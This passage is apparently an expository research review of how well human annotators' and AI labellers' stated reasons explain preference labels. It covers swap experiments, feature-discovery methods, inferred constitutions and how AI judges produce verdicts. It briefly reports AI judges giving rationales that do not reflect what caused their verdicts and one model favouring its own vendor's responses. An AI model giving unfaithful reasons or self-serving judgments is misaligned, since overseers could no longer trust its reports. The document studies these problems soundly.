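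Wu also had each justification classified by its content. The results were quite different from the headline figure, which seems to show that almost everyone behaved like this.

| Justification on a swapped trial | Number | Share of the 182 undetected swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen response | 18 | – |
| Content matches the response originally chosen | 69 | 37.9% |
| Content matches the swapped response | 42 | 23.1% |
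| Too vague to match either | 71 | 39.0% |

Only 42 of the justifications for undetected swaps matched the displayed response, as the one about Lucifer did. Another 69 described the response the person had really chosen. One praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original choice did. The other 71 were comments like "Good response. I like it", which matched neither response in particular. This is much better evidence that annotators' reasons are often uninformative than that they are always invented.

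The 69 cases also cast doubt on what "undetected" means. Somebody who describes the response she chose while the page displays another may not have read the page and may be writing from memory. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and workers who need a high approval rating to get into such studies have a reason not to tell a researcher that the website is broken. Someone who ignores a wrong page and accurately describes her real choice doesn't pose a problem for researchers trying to learn why A won.

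But even when a justification fits the response the participant originally chose, it may not be the real reason for the choice. The participant with the Columbus question remembered that one response had more detail. She may have chosen it for that, or she may have chosen it for its friendly tone and mentioned the detail because that was easiest to mention afterwards. Swapping the responses can show that some stated reasons are false, but not that the rest are true.

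The study is a single preprint with 50 participants, and language models did most of the classifying. Wu reports checking the first round of classifications by hand. A second set of models then audited the justifications that supposedly matched the swapped response and changed 13 classifications, a large number relative to a category of 42. Wu acknowledges that human validation would make these results more trustworthy. Participants also saw only one response while they wrote, whereas professional annotators can often see both throughout and would presumably notice more easily that something was wrong.

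Many of the choices may have reflected only weak preferences. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Someone who barely prefers A has little reason to object when a page shows B as her choice, and little to report about why she chose A.

Wu, who also tried the trick on language models, treats these results as a threat to RLHF. In a further experiment, Wu had to flip between a sixth and a third of the labels at random to halve the average gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, while the usual accuracy measure fell only slightly. But real annotation platforms don't swap responses after people choose. If an annotator clicks on A but can be talked into defending B, the label in the dataset is still A, and the direct damage is to the rationale stored with it.

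### Comparing what people say with what they choose

The stocking and swap experiments show that people's explanations can fail under conditions designed to make them fail, but not how good those explanations are the rest of the time. A fairer test is to ask people how much various qualities matter to them, estimate from their choices how much each quality actually affects what they choose, and compare the two. Psychologists call the estimation step policy capturing.

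Suppose an annotator says that correctness matters four times as much to her as brevity. A researcher gives her a long series of pairs in which every response already has a rating for both qualities. When response A is one point more correct and the two are equally brief, she picks A 73% of the time. When A is one point briefer and the two are equally correct, she picks it 88% of the time. Under the formula that links scores to labels in a reward model, these percentages correspond to gaps of about 1 and 2, which gives

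P(A preferred) = σ(1 × difference in correctness + 2 × difference in brevity)

So a point of brevity counts twice as much as a point of correctness. If A is one point more correct and B is one point briefer, the formula gives A a 27% chance of being chosen, although her stated priorities imply that A should usually win. Her description of herself is wrong, but it would have been right if she had said that brevity counts double, even if she couldn't explain any single choice.

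The method needs pairs in which the qualities vary separately. If the correct responses are nearly always the short ones, collecting more pairs like these won't show which quality the annotator cares about. The method also requires the researcher to rate the right qualities. If the annotator is reacting to tone, which the researcher hasn't rated, and friendly responses tend to be longer, the formula will wrongly attribute her choices to length.

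Even when an annotator's stated weights match her estimated weights, she may not have found them by introspection. Most people would guess that an annotator cares about correctness, so a stranger might guess her weights as well as she does. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a comparison with observers. If people describe the influences on their own choices no better than outsiders who know only the situation, they probably have no special access to those influences. The *Rabbit, Run* study is a simple version of this comparison. It tested a single quality, and readers clearly did no better than outsiders.

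Later attempts were less clear. As Johansson and colleagues recount in the 2006 paper, it proved extremely difficult to separate everything that could affect the two sets of reports, and the debate stalled unresolved. Critics argued that Nisbett's group had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed one of these, by Nisbett and a colleague, and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes, contrary to the original conclusion. The critics advised researchers to study the conditions under which people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

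For preference labels, how an annotator knows her own preferences matters less. She might know that she favours short answers because she feels drawn to them, or because she has noticed herself picking them all afternoon. Either way, her report is accurate and helps researchers predict what a model will learn from her labels. But the report describes her general tendency, so to explain why she picked A in the egg question, a researcher would still have to assume that this choice was typical of her.

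### Whether asking for a reason changes the choice

An annotator who has to explain every choice may choose differently from one who only clicks. A company might hope for this, since having to explain her choice gives her a reason to read both responses carefully. But it also gives her a reason to pick the response that is easier to defend. Suppose that in another comparison, response B irritates her, as the compliment did in the egg example, but is slightly more detailed. She would reject B if she only had to click. If she must write a sentence for a reviewer, "B is more detailed" is easier to submit than "B annoyed me", so she picks B and gives that reason. Her rationale may then be faithful, because expecting to write it helped determine her choice, but it explains a different label from the one she would otherwise have given.

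The swap experiments can't establish how common this is, because they don't compare people who had to explain themselves with people who didn't. Johansson and colleagues told all their participants in advance that they would have to explain some of their choices. Wu points out that writing a justification might make annotators more likely to notice a swap, because they engage more deeply with the text, or less likely, because they feel obliged to write something. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning annotators to explain their choices or not, and comparing the labels.

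There is better evidence that believing you made a choice affects what you choose later. Wu cites research in which people who were given a face they hadn't chosen later favoured it, and in which people who defended reversed versions of their own political views changed how they intended to vote. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted if they had reached it through a wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. Annotators don't normally receive false feedback, so none of this applies to them directly. But an annotator who has just written that she prefers concise answers might feel some pressure to prefer the next concise answer. If so, her choices would move towards the reasons she wrote early in the day, making those reasons more accurate as the day went on.

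Wu suggests that annotators could commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which would stop them from fitting the criteria to a choice they had already made. They could still ignore the criteria when they choose.

### Watching annotators read

Researchers can also learn something about a choice without asking the annotator. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three of the 300 annotators judged each pair, and the software recorded which words they uncovered and for how long. After each choice, the annotator picked one of five reasons: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other.

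Annotators read the rejected response less thoroughly. On average, they skipped about 22 words of it and about 16 of the response they chose, and most of the skipped words came near the end. They went back to the chosen response in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. When annotators re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they then chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting.

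Records like these can disprove a rationale. If an annotator writes that B's last paragraph contains a mistake but never uncovered that paragraph, the mistake can't be why she rejected B. If her reason is something like "more accurate", the record can at least show whether she read enough of both responses to compare them. De Langis and colleagues don't use the data this way, and their five options are too broad for this check to work well.

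The record can't prove that a rationale is true, because someone who read a passage could have had any reaction to it. One annotator, choosing between two answers about interesting flavourings for beef patties, paused for particularly long over a passage claiming that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon", and chose that response. They may have found the line funny, or puzzled over it and preferred the response for another reason. Going back to the favoured response is similarly ambiguous, since people may have already decided, or rereading may persuade them. Uncovering text with a mouse is also slower than ordinary reading, as several pilot participants complained, and may change how carefully people read.

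De Langis and colleagues randomised which response appeared on the left and found no bias towards either side. We therefore can't assume that annotators resemble Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who didn't realise that position had influenced their choice among identical stockings. Position may have less influence when the options differ, as the annotators' texts do.

### Whether the same person would choose the same way again

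Any account of an annotator's reasons assumes that the annotator has a stable preference to explain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this stability, in a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to questions they had really asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). In the other 24, they switched to the other response or possibly called it a tie.

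Participants were more consistent when their original preference was strong. When they had called one response much better, they favoured it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. Participants may also have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

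Ignoring ties, we would expect an annotator who picks her favoured response 80% of the time to make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Some of the remaining variation will have causes that she is unlikely to notice or write down, such as tiredness or a sentence she skimmed the second time. When she picks the response she usually rejects, an explanation based on her usual taste will support the other response, and one based on the response she chose may not apply when she sees the same pair again.

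## Inferring reasons from many labels

Researchers with thousands of labels can look for what winning responses have in common without explaining each win, so an annotator who changes her mind from one day to another is less of a problem. Policy capturing does this for one person, but only with qualities that the researcher has chosen in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds the qualities automatically, without needing written rationales, and applies it to seven preference datasets.

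### From two responses to a list of features

The method starts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers, then subtracted response B's numbers from response A's. The subtraction should largely cancel out what the responses share, such as the topic of boiled eggs, and leave a representation of how they differ. However, a reader can't interpret any of the 1,536 numbers that result.

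To get something readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, without using the labels. This is a small neural network that converts the 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, and then tries to reconstruct the originals from them. It is "sparse" because only about four of the 32 may be nonzero for an average pair. Under that limit, the network reconstructs best if each feature represents a difference that recurs in the dataset, such as one response having bullet points and the other not. A positive value means that A has more of the quality the feature represents, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the quality doesn't distinguish them.

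The features come without names. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with large values and asked it to describe the difference. They then tested the description on 300 other pairs, using a smaller model to choose which response fitted it better. They kept the description only if these choices correlated with the feature's values by more than chance could explain. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed. The test was fairly lenient, since the average correlation was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading the pairs behind them.

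Only now do the labels come in. For each feature, the researchers fitted this formula:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x)

Here z is the value of the feature, x is A's word count minus B's, and σ is the function that turns reward-model scores into probabilities. Both z and x are measured in standard deviations. The constant α is any general tendency to prefer A, γ is the effect of length, and β is the effect of the feature when length is held fixed.

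Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature is "opens with a compliment" and that α = 0, β = −0.4 and γ = 0.3, so annotators dislike compliments and like length. In the egg question, B has the compliment, so z = −1.5, and A is much shorter, so x = −2. The compliment in B adds 0.6 to A's score (−0.4 × −1.5) and A's shorter length subtracts 0.6 (0.3 × −2), which leaves A with a 50% chance. Without the compliment in B, A's chance would be σ(−0.6), or 35%. The formula includes length because responses with compliments may win about half the time overall if they are usually longer. Without x, the estimate of β would then be close to 0, even though annotators dislike compliments.

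Movva and colleagues report most results as a change in win rate. This is a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of a feature than its rival, minus its chance when it has less, with length held fixed. A change of −31 points means that, between two responses of equal length, the one with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%.

### Refusals, lists and sustainability

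That −31 is the effect of refusing a request on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public website where users compare two chatbots' responses. It is the largest effect in that dataset. When the researchers read the pairs in which the feature was strongest, they found that one response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request and the other had complied. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset, the preference is reversed, and engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points. Developers often combine datasets to train one reward model, and combining these two would train it on contradictory labels.

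The researchers also tested how the LMArena labels affect a reward model. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, then trained one model on the original data and another on the altered data. On the safety questions of a standard benchmark, where guessing would give 25%, the first model scored 8.9% and the second 46.2%, with no detectable loss elsewhere. Because this was an experiment, it shows that those labels were making the reward model unsafe, though not what the users who gave them were thinking.

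Researchers can easily infer the wrong reason from a pattern in preference labels. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which some annotators also explained their choices, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Annotators probably rejected these responses for being beside the point. It would be wrong to conclude that they dislike sustainability, and 75% of the dataset's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn that false reason and penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

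Feature names can also mislead because they are imprecise. In the Reddit dataset, where upvotes serve as labels, a feature named "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while one named "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features presumably detect different things, but readers can't tell from the names alone what Reddit users want.

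### How much the features explain

If the features captured everything that matters, they would predict choices as well as a reward model, which can use anything in the text. Movva and colleagues compared the two by AUC. Given one pair that response A won and one that response B won, AUC is the chance that a method gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Random guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766.

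About four active features per pair account for roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that part of the gap arises because the embeddings cover only the responses, not the prompt. The reward model's own predictions are also far from perfect, so neither it nor the features capture everything that determines the labels.

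The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations written by Community Alignment's annotators. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features. When the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive for the pair, 33.3% of the explanations matched, which suggests that the matching was lenient. The matching also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a response's flowing prose would match a feature about lists. The result is good evidence that the features cover the kinds of reasons people mention. It can't show that either the features or the explanations identify what caused the choice, because people often misjudge their own reasons.

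Some of the explanations contradict the average pattern. One annotator preferred a response about a historic restaurant in Barcelona because it mentioned "locally sourced and sustainable" ingredients. Anyone who explained this label by the dataset's 34-point penalty for sustainability would wrongly conclude that the mention counted against the response.

With enough labels from each person, researchers can learn somewhat more about what individuals prefer. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the effect of a feature varies between annotators. Annotators disagreed most about prose. Responses lose 48 points on average for using prose instead of lists, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. When the researchers gave each annotator a personal coefficient for this feature, based on up to 16 of that annotator's conversations,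 predictions of the annotator's other choices improved by at most 1.1%.

### What a dataset can measure and what annotators express

Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable in a dataset if the responses in a pair differ on it often enough, and expressed if the annotators' labels favour one side. For example, if both responses to every prompt opened with a compliment, the labels could not show whether annotators disliked compliments.

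The preferences that researchers can measure depend on how the developers produced the responses. Labelers for Community Alignment and for a dataset called PRISM got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 different language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that reflected diverse values, so the style is fairly constant and the responses differ in content, such as luxury against budget travel. Each group could choose only between the responses it got, so a difference in their expressed preferences would not show that PRISM's participants care about tone and Community Alignment's care about substance.

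A feature's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that annotators don't care about it. The feature may never have varied, or the embeddings may not have captured it. Correctness is the most important quality that embeddings may miss. Text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a claim is true, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, which would have included the egg question. If they had kept it, "about a week" and "two weeks" would probably have had similar embeddings, so the method could have attributed the fact-checker's choice only to things like brevity or the missing compliment.

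Movva and colleagues also say they can't be sure that any feature affects what people choose, because their method finds only correlations. Controlling for length removes one alternative explanation, but others remain. If friendly responses tend to contain better information, a friendliness feature will predict the choices of people who care only about information.

### Inferring written principles

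Other methods skip the embeddings and ask a language model to work out the reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned Anthropic's procedure around. Bai and colleagues had started with principles and used an AI labeller to produce labels. Findeis and colleagues start with labels and look for the principles, or "constitution", that would best reproduce them:

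maximise agreement(original labels, labels that model M gives when it follows constitution c), where c has at most n principles

A language model is shown each pair of responses and which one won, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one at random from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair in the dataset, recording whether it favours one response, favours the other or is irrelevant. Finally, the program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly.

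Findeis and colleagues first tried this on small artificial datasets with known rules, including one whose labels favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the true rules, which is reassuring, but real annotators rarely follow three simple rules without exception.

Success is harder to interpret on real human labels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, already agreed with most of the labels when asked simply which response was better, and following a constitution made almost no difference, so high agreement doesn't show that the principles helped. The researchers therefore also reversed all the labels, which forces the model to rely on the constitution. Agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one, and from 34% to 61% in a larger test. This shows that the principles carry information about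 the labels. However, a model that simply inverted its usual verdict would have reached about 73% in the smaller test, which is higher than the result with the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues call their constitutions a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data. Another list might reproduce the labels equally well, so agreement with the labels is no reason to treat either list as the annotators' actual reasons. The principles also tend to be broad. Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest principles or features from each method on each of five datasets, and found that 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted the labels, compared with 43 of their own 50 features. None of the principles captured LMArena users' dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues may not be neutral, since they were evaluating their own method, but the omission is striking because refusal has the largest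 effect in the dataset.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a short list of preferences that would cover most people. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and asked it why the user might have preferred the winner. It produced 4,469 distinct phrases. They merged similar phrases and dropped any category that applied to less than 1% of the data, which left 21 categories. Clarity applied to 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%.

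According to the abstract, these 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". In the body of the paper, however, the 89% is the share of GPT-4o's phrases that the categories cover, so it measures how varied GPT-4o's explanations were and is only weak evidence of how people differ. GPT-4o was also given the winner before it produced a reason, so it could cite thoroughness when the longer response won and conciseness when the shorter one did.

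Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the reasons on 50 people recruited online. Each saw 20 comparisons, learned which response someone else had preferred, and picked likely reasons from a list that included GPT-4o's suggestion, several decoys and "other". They picked GPT-4o's suggestion over 70% of the time and "other" only 8.35% of the time. But like Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers, these people hadn't made the choices they were explaining. Their answers show that the reasons are plausible, but not whether they are faithful. A useful control would be to give GPT-4o some comparisons with the labels reversed. If people picked those reasons just as often, the method would be producing plausible reasons for any label.

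### The same methods on AI labels

These methods do not depend on who gave the labels. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 response pairs that already had human labels, taken from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all the pairs and estimated each feature's effect separately for humans and for each model.

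The humans and the models agreed on roughly 70% of pairs, and their preferences mostly differed modestly. Claude and GPT-5.1 both favoured responses that fulfilled harmful requests less than humans did, by about six points of win rate. All three models preferred responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes to ones that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while humans leaned slightly the other way. GPT-5.1 also chose responses written by OpenAI models 12 points more often than humans did.

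Wedgwood and colleagues report larger differences for Reddit posts asking for legal advice, but these may be unreliable. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time on these posts and on questions about academia, while random choice would give 50%. Either GPT-5.1 systematically prefers the comments that Reddit users like less, or the labels were processed incorrectly. For example, the paper reports that Reddit users rate bot replies highly and GPT-5.1 dislikes them, which one might also expect if the human labels were reversed.

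The named features predicted the AI labels with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the model, while a neural network that did not have to be interpretable reached 0.81 to 0.84. The features therefore account for 35% to 47% of the achievable improvement over guessing. For human labels on the same three datasets, Movva and colleagues' features account for 70% to 93%. These figures suggest that AI labels are easier to predict than human labels but harder to explain in words, which weakly supports the vendors' claim about interpretability. The comparison is rough because Movva and colleagues fitted a separate set of 32 features to each dataset and used a different kind of model to estimate the achievable improvement. Running human and AI labels for the same pairs through one pipeline would settle the question.

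Earlier comparisons began with factors that researchers chose by hand. Wedgwood and colleagues place Li and colleagues' *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) in this group. Another early study, *Under the Surface* (2024), found that GPT-3's preferences between sentences correlated with simple word-level cues, while human preferences did not. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) reported that models weighted some factors differently from humans even when their overall performance looked strong, and that models were closer to humans when judging text than when writing it. The models in these studies are now old, so the specific differences may no longer hold.

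Similar averages don't imply similar reasons, either. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with human experts who rated pairs of code samples, and concluded that a model can match the overall "shape" of human opinion without learning what drives decisions in specific cases. A model with a constant bias in one direction can match the human median by accident.

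### When principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared labellers by the principles they side with. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each one. The principles were in consensus when at least one favoured a response and none opposed it, and the researchers counted how often the labeller chose the other response in these cases. When two principles favoured different responses, which happened in 15% to 20% of pairs, they recorded which principle the label agreed with. They used these conflicts to rank the principles for each labeller, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The last two columns of the table give the share of principle pairs that a labeller ranks in the opposite order from the human annotators.

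| Labeller | Goes against consensus, HH-RLHF | Goes against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Ranking differs from humans, HH-RLHF | Ranking differs from humans, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
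| Reward model trained on the human labels | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |

By this measure, the labels of the three stronger AI labellers are easier to explain than human labels, because they depart less often from what the written principles jointly recommend. GPT-4o's own figure means little, since its labels are being compared with its own reading of the principles. Claude's and DeepSeek's readings may also be closer to GPT-4o's than people's readings are. Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model, had a different result, so AI labels shouldn't be treated as a single category.

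Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary when an annotator goes against the consensus. That seems too harsh, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles. An annotator who rejected a response for a factual error might have had a good reason that the list doesn't cover.

The human and AI rankings differ. In the HH-RLHF conflicts, human annotators most often sided with the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The three stronger AI labellers mostly ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views highest. But human labels also differ when the question changes. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety, and the ranking from the safety labels differs from the overall one on 32.1% of principle pairs. That is more than the difference between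 any of the three stronger AI labellers and the humans on the same data.

### Features inside a reward model

The reward models in the table rank the principles much as the human annotators do, but the features that explain a model's scores may not be the humans' reasons. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose features are easy to inspect. They kept the first half of a language model, added a sparse autoencoder to the end of it, and calculated the score as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, r = Σ wᵢzᵢ. When they changed the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of safe responses rose and other scores barely moved, so the feature does help cause the model's score. The annotators may still have had other reasons. Suppose a thousand annotators check facts and the correct responses happen to be shorter.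 A reward model trained on their labels may reward brevity, and inspecting its features would correctly show this, although none of the annotators cared about brevity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, constructed about 2,500 preference pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, and trained a similar reward model on about 1,000 of them. The features they extracted can't be an annotator's reasons for preferring one answer, because the researchers determined the preferences when they built the pairs.

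## How an AI labeller produces a verdict and a reason

Statistical methods for inferring reasons work the same way on human and AI labels. With an AI labeller, researchers can also follow a single verdict from input to output, because they write the input and can save everything the model produces.

### One comparison from start to finish

Lee and colleagues' 2023 procedure for comparing RLAIF with RLHF shows the basic steps clearly. Their labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model with no special training as a judge. For each comparison, it received one prompt, which began with instructions. The short version of the instructions was to act as an expert rater and pick the better of two summaries. The detailed version also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for human annotators do. Some prompts then included solved examples. Every prompt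 then gave the original text and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and ended with the unfinished line "Preferred Summary=".

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the end of the unfinished line and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

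Suppose, with invented numbers, that the egg question goes through this procedure with response A as number 1. The model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, and irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.20. A's share is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. The researchers then swap the responses. With B as number 1, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.44 and "2" a probability of 0.36, so A's share is 0.36 / 0.80, or 45%. The average of 75% and 45% is 60%, so the label is 60% for A and 40% for B.

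In this example, the model favoured whichever response came first. PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position in both orders on 18% of real pairs, almost always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so on 56%, almost always favouring the second. Averaging the two runs reduces the effect of order on the label but also hides that effect. Two runs that each gave A 60% would produce the same label as this example, even though order made no difference. Explaining the label therefore requires both original numbers.

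A percentage also trains the reward model differently from a human annotator's click. For this label the penalty is

−0.6 · log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 · log σ(r_B − r_A)

The penalty is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. If the label were simply "A", a larger gap would always reduce the penalty.

### What asking for reasoning changed

Lee and colleagues also tested a version with reasoning. They first asked the model to explain which summary was better, and its rationales averaged 61 tokens. They then added each rationale to the original prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The table shows how often the resulting verdicts matched human labels on three tasks when the prompts contained no solved examples.

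| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Reasoning added a little over one point with short instructions and almost nothing with detailed ones. Lee and colleagues point out that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of summary comparisons, slightly below the labeller's 78%. But they tested the labeller only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, which probably made its task easier.

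A further experiment shows that the rationale can affect the verdict. The researchers had the model write 16 rationales per prompt, with some randomness in the wording, and averaged the resulting verdicts. At the most random setting, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. Only the rationales had changed, so they must have altered some verdicts. In one comparison, about kittens adopted with a parasite, the usual rationale favoured Summary 1. A more random one favoured Summary 2 for including the Giardia diagnosis, which only Summary 1 mentions. This mistake can't justify preferring Summary 2, but it may well have caused the verdict.

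### Labelling from written principles

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues gave the labeller a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, many of them similar, and a program drew one at random for each comparison. The label came from the probabilities the labeller assigned to the two letters. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train one reward model.

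Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle from one comparison to the next made the reward model more robust. To explain a label, researchers need to know which principle was drawn for that comparison, not just the full list, so the dataset has to record it.

When the labeller reasoned first, it usually named the better reply in its reasoning, so the probability of the matching letter was close to 100%. That probability mostly reflects what the labeller has just written, so a near tie can look as decisive as an easy case. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, so that 99% became 60%. This worked better in training, but a reward model then learns the same score gap of 0.41 from every confident verdict. Sampling several lines of reasoning for each comparison would recover some information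 about how close the choice was, but would require more computation.

### Before the verdict, after it, or in the instructions

If an AI labeller gives its verdict before explaining it, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. The explanation may still be accurate if the same features of the responses led to both, but a reader can't judge its accuracy by how convincing it is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty in checking AI judges, whose output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

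Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, since the model computes the final probabilities from all the text so far. But that text also includes the two responses, so the labeller can react to the compliment in response B without mentioning it in the reasoning. The labeller may also favour A from the start, and that preference could produce both the reasoning and the verdict. Deleting the reasoning would then leave the verdict unchanged.

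Even when developers ask for reasoning before the verdict, the reasoning can open with the verdict. One rationale that Lee and colleagues print begins "Summary 2 is better" and then gives reasons. Those reasons could not have affected the opening sentence, and in the final step the model mostly has to repeat it. When the prompt included a solved example that rated each summary's coherence, accuracy and coverage before choosing, the model's rationale followed that order. Agreement with human labels was no higher with the example (77.4%) than without it (78.0%).

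In a related experiment, Bai and colleagues asked a model to criticise its own harmful replies and then rewrite them. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. Although the task was rewriting rather than labelling, it shows that producing an explanation first can make little difference to how well a model does.

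An AI labeller may not follow a reason given in its instructions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing the numbers on a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring responses, while keeping the description of each level. A judge that relied only on the descriptions should give the same ratings once the researchers convert the numbers back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the numbers changed the scores at least as much as simply repeating the test did. The numbering affected every judge to some extent, though the size of the effect varied widely.

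Instructions can also omit things that human raters take for granted. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges came closest to human ratings when the rubric described something visible in the text. They did worse when the meaning of a rubric level seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on knowledge of similar texts. An AI labeller may follow the rubric literally and still disagree with people who applied unwritten conventions.

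### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use AI judges for much more than replacing human preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statistical survey, describes how the same methods spread to evaluating models and then to rewards based on rubrics, which let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

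A labeller with a rubric needn't compare two responses. For the egg question, it might check separately whether a response gives the correct storage time, answers directly and avoids flattery. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, judges whether a response satisfies each item and which step of the response is responsible. Two of the researchers checked 664 items by hand and agreed with the model on 89.3% of them. When the researchers and the model both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) uses five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to grade every response against separate items and return the results in a fixed data format.

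These records are more detailed than a single letter, and a reader can check an item like "gives the correct storage time" against the response. But each item is itself a small verdict, and its cause is still open to question. Models generally fill in a form from top to bottom, so if the explanation field is below the verdict field, the model writes its reason after its verdict.

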